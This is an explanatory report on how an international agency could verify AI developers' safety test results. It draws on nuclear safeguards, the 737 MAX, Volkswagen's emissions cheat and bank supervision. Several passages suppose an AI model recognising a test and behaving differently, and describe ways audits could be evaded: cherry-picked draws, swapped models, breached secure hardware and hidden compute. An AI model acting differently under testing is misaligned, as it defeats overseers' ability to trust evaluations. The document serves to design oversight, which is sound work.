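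Data centres on a country's own soil would help less if foreign companies ran them. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest, and they or their governments could disable the machines from abroad. An agency that rented computers in London from an American company would therefore still depend on the US government.

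The Oxford researchers want Britain to join countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in building frontier models, through a consortium based on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. That would be far more expensive than testing other people's models, and it would not reveal whether an American model had dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to rob a bank. But it would give the members their own model to offer in exchange for access to another.

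An easier option is for countries to share what they learn. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing testing methods and knowledge of what advanced models can do, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway would benefit from AISI's findings without negotiating with any developer, as long as the companies and Washington let AISI see the models.

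## How do inspectors in other fields check evidence supplied by those they inspect?

Most inspectors rely on those they inspect for part of their evidence. Nuclear inspectors start from what countries declare, and the regulators of aircraft, cars and banks start from what companies report. All of them also measure some things themselves, and all have missed something serious.

### Nuclear safeguards

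The IAEA's safeguards are checks meant to detect a country diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept these checks in agreements that follow a common model, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. The country supplies most of the figures. It keeps an account of its nuclear material, sends the IAEA an initial report, and then reports every change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened.

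The IAEA may not simply accept a country's account of its nuclear material. In the IAEA's wording, verification "shall include, inter alia, independent measurements and observations". But inspectors must also make full use of the country's accounting system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. How much they inspect depends partly on how good that system is, including how independent it is of the plants' operators.

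For each site, or part of a site, the calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If a count finds 507 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, perhaps because of theft, slightly inaccurate scales or uranium stuck to the pipes. The IAEA therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate to within 4 kg, a gap of 3 kg is no cause for alarm.

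Counting nuclear material becomes a weaker check as plants get bigger. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A 1% measurement error is 1 kg at a plant that handles 100 kg of plutonium a year, but 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, at one that handles 8,000 kg. Cameras and seals help by showing whether anyone has moved material between counts.

An operator who wanted to cheat could also hand over false samples or tamper with the scales. Inspectors may therefore watch the operator take samples, get duplicates, check the calibration of the instruments and bring their own equipment.

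The IAEA's samples go to its laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria and to a network of 26 approved laboratories, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The laboratories use samples of nuclear material to check a country's figures, while environmental samples can reveal traces of undeclared material or work. The network covers 13 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the European Commission. Britain's national nuclear laboratory runs one of the two British members (UKNNL, 2026), and the other is at Aldermaston, the home of Britain's nuclear warhead programme.

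The IAEA relies on laboratories that belong to governments with interests of their own, and checks them by regularly comparing their results. An AI agency could copy this arrangement, but its laboratories would need the developer's servers or a copy of the weights to test a closed model, whereas a laboratory that has a gram of uranium needs nothing more from the country that supplied it.

Members also help with equipment, so even after decades of work the IAEA isn't self-sufficient. For example, Germany's support programme delivered software for the inspectors' next handheld radiation detector. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists, among other needs, the timely replacement of critical instruments in the laboratory network.

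### What inspectors may see

On routine visits, nuclear inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance and look at the records. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice for plants with the most sensitive material and usually a week for others, though they may make some visits unannounced. They can spend at most a sixth of a person-year on routine inspections at a reactor. A country can reject individual inspectors and can insist that they examine its most sensitive designs on its own premises. AI developers would probably ask for similar terms.

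If a country's explanations seem inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may include new locations but needs the country's agreement. If the two sides disagree, the IAEA's board can call on the country to act without delay. If inspectors still can't rule out that nuclear material has been diverted, the board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification visits and other field activities at over 1,300 sites that year. The IAEA reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states. The other 15 were under an old version of the agreement for countries with little nuclear material, and that version restricts what the IAEA can check.

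### Where nuclear inspections fell short

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. Routine inspections had missed it because they concentrated on the material that Iraq declared. Carlson (2006), in *Experience and Challenges in WMD Treaty Verification*, also mentions secret programmes in Iran and Libya. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* describes the efforts to detect undeclared activities that followed the discovery in Iraq. Their main result was the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not yet brought it into force.

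The IAEA's own measurements cast doubt on what North Korea told its inspectors. North Korea made its first declaration in May 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, and said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. But when the IAEA analysed samples of the plutonium and the waste, it found that they did not match and that there had probably been several rounds of separation. The IAEA couldn't tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

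To find out, the IAEA asked to visit two sites it believed were connected with nuclear waste. From 1993, North Korea denied it the access it needed, and the IAEA (2002) reported almost a decade later that it still couldn't verify the 1992 declaration. Samples that North Korea had allowed inspectors to take showed that its account was wrong, but the IAEA couldn't learn the true account without access that only North Korea could give.

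Good measurements can quickly go out of date, as they did in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities since. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA can't say how much there is now, in what form or where. Satellite images have shown vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

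The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026, 17 months had passed since it lost track of Iran's stockpile. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had still not let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

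Iran argues that the attacks and the threat of more have made normal inspections impossible. The IAEA did withdraw its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety, though it says they have long been ready to return. Its board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, but two months later inspectors were still waiting. An AI agency that lost access to a developer would be in a similar position, but the developer might have a new model within months.

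### Aircraft: company staff who sign for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a new aircraft on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything. For the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing supplied the designs, safety analyses and most of the test data. FAA pilots flew the aircraft and the agency kept some decisions for itself, but employees paid by Boeing made the rest.

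The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful as it had first told the FAA. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

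An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. In 2020, a US House committee found that Boeing had concealed a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

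An AI agency may be tempted to delegate work to developers, since they know their models best and skilled testers are scarce. The MAX case suggests that an agency can't sensibly decide what to delegate until it understands the product, and that a developer should have to report any change that makes an earlier finding obsolete. The case also shows the risk of countries accepting each other's approvals. Most countries had relied on the FAA's judgement of the MAX, but after the second crash China and the EU grounded it before the United States did.

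### Cars: a test that the car could recognise

Companies that sell cars in the United States test their own cars' emissions and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the standard test from the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and to turn the emission controls on fully only when they detected it. If the agency repeated the test, it would get the same clean result as Volkswagen, however many cars it tried.

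The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. They fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California in 2013. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. For more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

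Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it. In both cases the remedy is to measure ordinary use. The West Virginia researchers could do this because they had access to the cars and their instruments sampled the exhaust without relying on the cars' software. For a public model, an agency could open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer. For a model that only the company's staff use, the closest equivalent to exhaust measurements is a log on the company's own servers.

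### Banks: a second model beside the bank's own

Large banks may use their own risk models to calculate how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) they must hold. A bank can hold less capital if its model makes its loans look safe, so supervisors have to approve the models. Some supervisors also run their own models. In its annual stress test, the US Federal Reserve collects detailed data on large banks' loans and trades and uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. The largest banks also run their own stress tests, so the results can be compared.

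Supervisors have also compared banks with each other. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, reported on an exercise in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of lending to the same borrowers. The estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. In 2017 the committee agreed to limit how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. For most purposes, a bank's risk-weighted assets, on which the requirement depends, can't total less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives.

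An AI agency could set a similar floor by treating a model as at least as capable as the agency's standard test had found, whatever the developer's own tests showed. The floor would not account for an ability that neither side's tests had revealed.

The Federal Reserve's second model checks the bank's calculations, but it still runs on the bank's data and covers only the scenarios that supervisors thought to test. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, had grown so fast that its first stress test was not due until 2024. Even if tested earlier, it might have passed, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years assumed falling rates.

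### Does the comparison with uranium hold?

Uranium and AI models differ in ways that affect almost everything an inspector does.

| | Nuclear material | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What does the inspector measure? | Mass and composition, on which competent laboratories should agree | Success in a test, which depends on the tools, instructions and token budget |
| What does a clean result show? | The declared material is there, within a known margin | These testers did not find the ability |
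| What happens if a thief takes some? | The stock shrinks | The thief has a copy and the original is unchanged |
| What traces remain? | Particles, waste and gaps in the stock | Mainly log entries, which the company keeps |
| How soon does the finding go out of date? | When inspectors can no longer be sure that nobody has moved the material | When the developer updates the model or somebody finds better tools for it |

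The third row weakens the analogy most. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram that leaves one place must either turn up in another or go missing. Model weights can't be accounted for this way, since a company could declare one copy, show it to inspectors and run a second copy elsewhere.

Timescales also differ between nuclear and AI inspection. When the IAEA estimates how long a country would need to get material for a bomb, it calls anything up to two years "near term". Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, while a dangerous change to an AI system might conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds. He is unsure, and thinks the most dangerous activities may turn out to take months.

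Brundage nevertheless favours an IAEA for AI. He thinks computing power is much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because the most advanced chips depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, and one maker of the machines that print them, the Dutch company ASML. An agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but it would struggle with the top thousand, and might not notice if a company switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

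He also argues that governments share an interest in stopping AI from going rogue or helping people make biological weapons, so they could agree on a basic set of rules and have every large developer audited against them. But he wrote during the bombing of Iran, and concluded that an agency wouldn't be enough by itself. Few people doubted the IAEA's main findings there, and this didn't prevent a war.

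Wasil (2024) is more cautious in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* He notes that the atomic bombs of 1945 had made the nuclear danger obvious before governments founded the IAEA, but experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. The IAEA also can't punish anyone. It reports to its members and the Security Council, where one permanent member can block action, as Russia did when the chemical weapons inspectorate found Syria in violation of its obligations. Wasil still values trusted inspectors, because much of what the world knew about Iran's nuclear programme in the 2000s came from them.

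That objection about enforcement applies to nearly any international body. It is a reason to expect less of an AI agency, but not to prefer one without inspectors.

Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools individually, because critics often reject the analogy between nuclear and AI verification as a whole. Several of the tools don't require radioactive material. Krawec argues that the IAEA's strength lies in comparing what states report, what inspectors collect, and what appears in other sources, such as news reports and scientific papers.

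Krawec rates a shared database of public information about AI models and chips as highly feasible, since researchers could build it without permission from any company or government. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent to a nuclear stock list, gets a low rating because it requires an agency with the power to demand it. The tools she rates most feasible would therefore do the least to reduce an agency's dependence on what companies choose to make public.

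The nuclear comparison is most useful for hardware, which inspectors can count, and for inspection rules, such as the duty to take independent measurements and the right to duplicate samples. The emissions case is closer to judging what a model can do, because the result depends on the test and the product may behave differently while being tested. The 737 MAX case better shows what happens when a regulator relies on company insiders.

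The countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, don't have to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. They have voluntarily offered to place only some of their facilities under safeguards. An AI agency with the same exemption would have no right to inspect most of the leading developers, which are based in those two countries.

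## Can an agency check reported results without repeating every test?

An AI agency could check a company's test results by repeating a random sample of the tests and comparing the results, much as nuclear inspectors check a country's accounts of its nuclear material. This would be good at catching a company that had misreported many results, and would take much less work than repeating every test.

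### Fixing the list before the draw

Suppose a company reports 500 results for a new model, including that the model robbed the copied bank in 5% of attempts. The agency checks the results in four steps.

1. The company lists all 500 results, with the test, model version, settings and number of attempts behind each, and commits to the list so that any later change would show.
2. A random draw picks some of the results.
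3. The company hands over the materials for those tests, and the agency runs them again on the same model.
4. The agency compares its numbers with the company's and investigates any gap that is too large to put down to luck.

The company has to commit to its entries before the draw, because otherwise it could correct the ones it knew the agency would check. It can commit without revealing the list by publishing a hash of each entry, which is a short code computed from the entry that changes if even one character of the entry changes. An entry as short as "5%" would be easy to guess by trial and error, so the company adds a secret random string to each entry before hashing it.

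A company could choose a flattering sample, and governments might suspect the agency of choosing a damaging one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes using a public network that issues a new random number every few seconds. Several independent servers record when the company's hashes arrive, and a number the network issues shortly afterwards determines the sample. Anyone can later check that the company opened the right entries. The draw is fair as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and too few of the network's operators collude to control the number.

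A company could still cheat by committing to the same list several times, in a different order each time, and showing the agency only a version whose draw missed the false entries. In one of Karamuk and colleagues' examples, 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor draws 100. A single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but if the company secretly gets five draws, at least one misses them all 88% of the time. To prevent this, the company and the agency agree on a name for the audit in advance, and the servers accept only one list under that name. The agency then asks the servers directly what the company registered, so the company can't abandon an unlucky draw and blame a technical fault. However, a real fault at one server also makes the audit fail.

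### How many results to repeat

Suppose d of the N results on the list are false, and the agency repeats n of them. Each false result has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the agency accepts a chance β of missing them all, it can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

If 25 of 500 reported results are false and the agency accepts a 5% chance of missing them all, it needs to re-run about 500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/25)) ≈ 56.5 results, or 57 in practice. The exact calculation, which allows for the list getting shorter with each draw, gives 56.

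| False results among the 500 | Re-runs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 475 |
| 5 | 226 |
| 10 | 130 |
| 25 | 57 |
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 15 |

The number of tests an agency must re-run depends much less on how many results were reported than on what share of them are false. If 5% of 5,000 reported results were false, the agency would need to re-run only about 60.

The top row is the most troubling, because a company that wants to hide its model's ability to rob banks may need to falsify only one result. To deal with this, an agency could repeat every result that bears directly on a danger threshold, of which there might be 20, and a random sample of the other 480.

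### Allowing for luck

The formula assumes that the agency will always detect a false result when it repeats the test. But a model can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so the agency can mistake an honest result for a false one, or the reverse.

Suppose a company reports that its model succeeds on the bank test 5% of the time, but the model succeeds four times when the agency repeats the test 20 times. If the true rate were 5%, four or more successes would happen by luck only about 1.6% of the time. For a single result, that is good reason to be suspicious.

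A single suspicious mismatch is much weaker evidence of misreporting if the agency has repeated 57 results. If each honestly reported result has a 1.6% chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one among the 57 is 1 − 0.984⁵⁷, or about 60%. An agency that made an accusation after any such mismatch would therefore accuse an honest company more often than not.

The agency could instead treat four successes as a reason to run the test another 100 times. A model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed 12 or more times in about 0.4% of these second rounds, while a model with a true rate of 20% would do so in about 99% of them. This adds little testing overall, since an honest company would trigger a second round only about once in 57 results.

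The first round also misses some false results. A model with a true rate of 20% has only a 59% chance of succeeding four or more times in 20 attempts. To keep the 95% chance of catching at least one of 25 such results, the agency would have to repeat about 100 results instead of 57. At $10 an attempt, the first round would cost about $20,000, compared with $100,000 to repeat all 500 results.

The company's figure may also be due to chance. If its 5% came from one success in 20 attempts, the agency's four successes in 20 are only weak evidence of a real difference. When two teams each test the same model 20 times and get five successes between them, the second team will get at least four of the five about 17% of the time. The company therefore has to commit to the number of attempts as well as the percentage.

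### Making the company do most of the work

For tests made up of many short questions, the agency can choose the questions itself and still let the company run most of them. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) calculate how little checking the agency has to do. Suppose a company claims that its model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the agency wants to know whether that figure is off by a percentage point or more. The agency would need to score about 10,000 answers on its own, but only a few hundred with the company's help.

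In the simplest version, the agency sends the company about 10,000 questions, and the company returns a score for each. The agency checks that the average matches the claim, then scores a few hundred randomly chosen answers itself. To shift the average by one point, the company would have to falsify at least one score in 100, and 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false score. Couteau and colleagues also prove that the agency can't check the result with much less work than this.

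Their method works only if both sides score the same unchanged model. It also becomes less precise if they grade differently, which is common when people or other AI models judge whether an answer is harmful. With this method, the agency can detect only errors larger than twice the average disagreement between the graders. For example, if the agency's graders and the company's disagree completely on 3% of answers and agree on the rest, the agency can't detect an error of less than six points.

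### Tests that never reach the list

Neither method can find a test that the company ran but didn't report, or one it should have run but didn't. Medicine usually deals with this problem by having researchers register a study before they run it. An AI company could likewise tell the agency in advance which tests, set-ups and scoring rules it planned to use, so that the agency could see if any results were missing.

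*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers, at a minimum, to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also disclose whether they had registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. A company that had registered "more than two robberies in 100 attempts means the model is dangerous" would have trouble explaining away five.

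*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes registration, in which evaluators commit to an analysis plan in advance, as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It also reports that the choice of scoring method alone can create an apparent safety finding or reverse it, and identifies 29 analysis choices that researchers can settle in advance. Even with only two options for each, there would be more than 500 million ways to analyse the same tests.

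Registering test plans in advance would probably work less well for AI than for medicine. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial first, because it needs patients and hospitals. An AI company can try five test set-ups over a weekend and then register the one that gives the most reassuring results. Registering the plan before training ends would help, since the finished model wouldn't exist yet. Letting the agency add a few tests to the plan would also help.

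### Tests that don't try hard enough

If the company's testers made only a feeble attempt at the bank, a re-run check would repeat it and agree with the result.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify a set of assumptions, three of which concern tests of existing models. The first is that the testers have thought of every way the model could do harm. The second is that if a model fails the practice task, it would also fail at the real crime. This is wrong if there is an easier way to commit the crime, such as tricking a bank clerk over the phone. The third is that the testers have got the model to show everything it can do.

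Barnett and Thiergart think a company may be able to justify the third assumption when the worry is about human criminals, provided the testers have more to work with than the criminals would. If testers can fine-tune a version without safeguards and still fail, they have reason to think a customer with ordinary access would fail too. When the worry is that the model might act on its own, there is no human attacker to compare the testers with, so they would have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could justify claiming to have done that at present.

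The agency can test a written assumption. For example, it could spend a week trying to beat five of the results in its sample. If the success rate at the bank rose from 5% to 40%, the company's assumption about elicitation would be false, and the agency would have reason to doubt the other results that depended on it. This would take a lot of staff time, but it is probably a better use of that time than repeating another 50 tests exactly.

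Assumptions can also stop being true. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about the bank might hold only for budgets up to 50 million tokens and the tools available in November.

### Is it the same model?

A company could report results for one model, give the agency another to test and sell a third, even without meaning to deceive anyone. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often change a model between the outside tests and the public release. The easiest check is to repeat some tests through the public interface after release and compare the scores. That would reveal a large change in the model's abilities, but might miss a small one that mattered.

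A hash of the weights and the code that runs them would be much more precise, because even a tiny change to either would alter it. But if the company computes the hash, it could send the agency the hash of one model while running another, so the hash has to come from something the company can't tamper with.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, is meant to solve this problem. It runs only agreed code and hides the data inside, even from the machine's owner. The chip can compute a hash of the model it is running and sign the hash with a key locked inside the hardware. An inspector could then compare the hash from the test with the one from the released model.

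*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses sealed hardware to run whole tests. The company loads its model, the agency loads its questions, the hardware runs the test, and a signed result goes to a public registry. The company never sees the questions and the agency never sees the weights, which would ease two of the worries that make companies and testers reluctant to share. A protocol called SVIP uses a model's internal states to show which model produced a particular output. According to *AI Identity* (2026), sealed hardware doesn't show this, because it establishes only which code ran.

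However, sealed hardware can be breached. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers and companies found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024. It also mentions a graduate student who broke an Intel security chip with a laptop. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the feature on Nvidia's H100 worked only for models that fit on a single chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that sealed hardware can already support some checks but is probably not secure against every state.

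How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Most companies would probably not break into their own chips, because getting caught would cause a scandal. A government that wanted to hide a model's abilities would have more skill and less to fear. An agency needs only a few trustworthy chips to run a test, but proving that the company's customers get the same model would require the feature on every chip that serves them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion if the existing ones proved too insecure.

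*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a way to check a model in use without special hardware. An auditor chooses at random which real requests to examine and publishes a hash of that choice before the first request arrives. The auditor judges the outcomes afterwards and then reveals the choice. Because neither the model nor the company can tell which requests will be examined, the model can't behave better for them and the company can't switch to a safer model. But the agency would need records of what real customers asked, and customers may rarely make the kinds of requests it is worried about. If one request in a million is an attempted bank robbery, a sample of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of containing one.

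### Records of computing use

A company might also have a stronger model that it hasn't disclosed. Baker and colleagues propose looking for one by accounting for the company's computing power. The company would declare what its large data centres have been used for, and inspectors would check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, that the chips weren't also used for something else, and that there are no hidden data centres.

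The inspectors check the declared work by repeating random pieces of it on chips they trust. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same idea to companies that fine-tune models for other people. The company seals a record of every training step, and the auditor replays a random selection, with the same arithmetic as in the re-run check. The auditor has to replay steps because a valid hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since the company sealed it, and the record could have been false from the start.

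Inspectors could look for undeclared work by putting power meters on the chips and checking whether they used more electricity than the declared work needed. This could expose a secret training run but would almost certainly miss a secret test. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. On the rough estimate used earlier, the 355 hacking attempts that the UK's institute makes for each model take at most about 1.8 × 10²² operations in total. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish them in half an hour. If the inspectors' measurements were accurate to 1%, about seven hours of work a month on that cluster could go undetected.

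Built-in chip security might do better. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for every job they ran, without letting the company delete a certificate or refuse to make one. An agency could then count the company's tests and compare the number with the list of 500. But this would need the same hardware security that researchers keep breaking.

### Employees who know

Hiding a bad result from colleagues is often harder than hiding it from an inspector. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, 529 in Meta's Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in Google's Gemini paper. Some of those people would know about a missing test.

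Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors. An engineer who read a list of 500 reported results could notice that an alarming one from March was missing. Employees could also meet inspectors in person at regular intervals, so that someone with a concern to report wouldn't stand out, and they could be paid for reports that proved correct. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.

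Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteed asylum and other protections for people who report violations of an international agreement, along with reporting channels that a hostile government couldn't monitor. Their paper is about agreements between rival states, so these measures may sound excessive for an employee in California. An international agency couldn't itself grant asylum or stop a company from suing a former employee, so it would depend on its member states for both.

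Employees are a less reliable check if a company shares a secret with only a few loyal people. They will also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will know what happened. An agency should probably treat a whistleblower's report mainly as a lead, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. But if an employee identifies a particular missing test, the agency knows which record to demand, which it could not learn from a random sample.

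National intelligence services are another source of information. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from member states' agencies instead of discovering them itself. Intelligence could help an AI agency find a secret data centre, but the agency would have to rely on governments that choose what to pass on.

### What is ready now

Scher and Thiergart separate three problems in checking another country's evaluations: confirming that the right model is being tested, protecting both sides' secrets, and making sure the test measures what it should. They consider the first two nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though the solutions may not work on existing chips. The third is a long scientific project. Their estimates of how long each mechanism would take date from November 2024.

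| Mechanism | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Companies report their own results | Under a year, but gives very little confidence alone (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Proof that the tested model is the released one | One to four years, and perhaps new chips (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Chip security strong enough for rival states | Between two years and never, according to experts (UN Scientific Advisory Board) |
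| Power meters to account for computing use | Unsolved technical problems, and nobody has yet made suitable sensors at scale (Baker and colleagues) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart), but how well they would work is unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Proof that testers drew out a model's full ability | May be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI (Scher and Thiergart) |

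The most useful options for a new agency are whistleblower programmes and the re-run check. The re-run check needs no new technology if the agency uses the company's servers. To run it on servers that neither side could tamper with, the agency would need the small, jointly secured computing clusters that Baker and colleagues list among the things still to be built.

They also point out that a set of checks is only as strong as the weakest one, because a cheat will target whichever is easiest to beat. A company that faced sealed hardware and power meters but no questions about elicitation could test its model badly and report the results accurately. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, so at least one government tester has some experience with the hardware. Brundage and colleagues also want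 the leading companies to begin trials of the two highest levels of auditing.

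## Could national AI institutes pool their computing power and tests?

A new agency would start without the testers, chips and developer agreements it needs to carry out re-run checks. National AI institutes have some of each. Governments could share their institutes' work with the agency, as IAEA members share their laboratories with the IAEA, and avoid paying twice for the same resources.

Ten testing bodies already cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI is coordinating in 2026. They belong to Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its three published joint tests are the best evidence of what pooling would involve.

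### What there is to pool

Britain has the best-funded institute, AISI, and in October promised it another £120 million. Joint funding has been harder to find. Delegates at the network's first meeting, in November 2024, pledged $11 million, but the money was for research on deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

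The joint tests give a rough idea of how many people each member can spare. The report on the third test, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), credits 70 contributors. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the order of the names to estimate which member each contributor came from. They also checked the published accounts of all three tests to see who had run the models.

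| Member | People credited, July 2025 | Joint tests in which it ran models | Part in the July 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 | 3 | Led and ran the fraud and data-leak tests |
| UK | 11 | 3 | Led the hacking tests and ran models |
| Australia | 14 | 2 | Ran models in the hacking tests |
| South Korea | 7 | 1 | Tried other settings and model sizes |
| France | 6 | 1 | Wrote new tasks and tried another scoring prompt |
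| EU AI Office | 4 | 1 | Ran models in the hacking tests |
| Japan | 3 | 1 | Translated and scored in Japanese |
| US | None | 1 | Did not take part |
| Canada | 9 | 0 | Translated and scored in Farsi, analysed hacking logs |
| Kenya | 4 | 0 | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and scored in Kiswahili |

These numbers are a poor measure of permanent staff. Australia has the longest list partly because it borrowed researchers from five outside organisations, including the national science agency CSIRO, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

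Software is the easiest thing to share. Several members used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which are free programs for running tests. For the July 2025 hacking tests, the members used code from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although the US did not take part.

The joint tests needed little computing power. The hacking part had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. One model in one set-up could therefore use at most about 3 billion tokens, a sixth of what AISI allows for its own hacking tasks. At 20 cents per million tokens, the rate used earlier, that would cost about $600. People's time was probably scarcer. The fraud and data-leak part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages for two models, which left 2,808 records for people to read and score.

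Access to unreleased models is the scarcest resource, and the joint tests hardly involved it. Nearly all the models they tested had weights that anyone could download. The one exception was a closed model that Seah and colleagues do not name. AISI has tested many models before release under its own agreements. To make such a test joint, the developer would have to give up to nine more testers access to the model, or AISI would have to run everyone's tests.

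### Three joint tests

The first joint test, in October and November 2024, was meant to show whether institutes could test models together. The US, UK and Singapore ran Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to see whether the model would make up answers. The US also ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* concedes that the mathematics and reading questions were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

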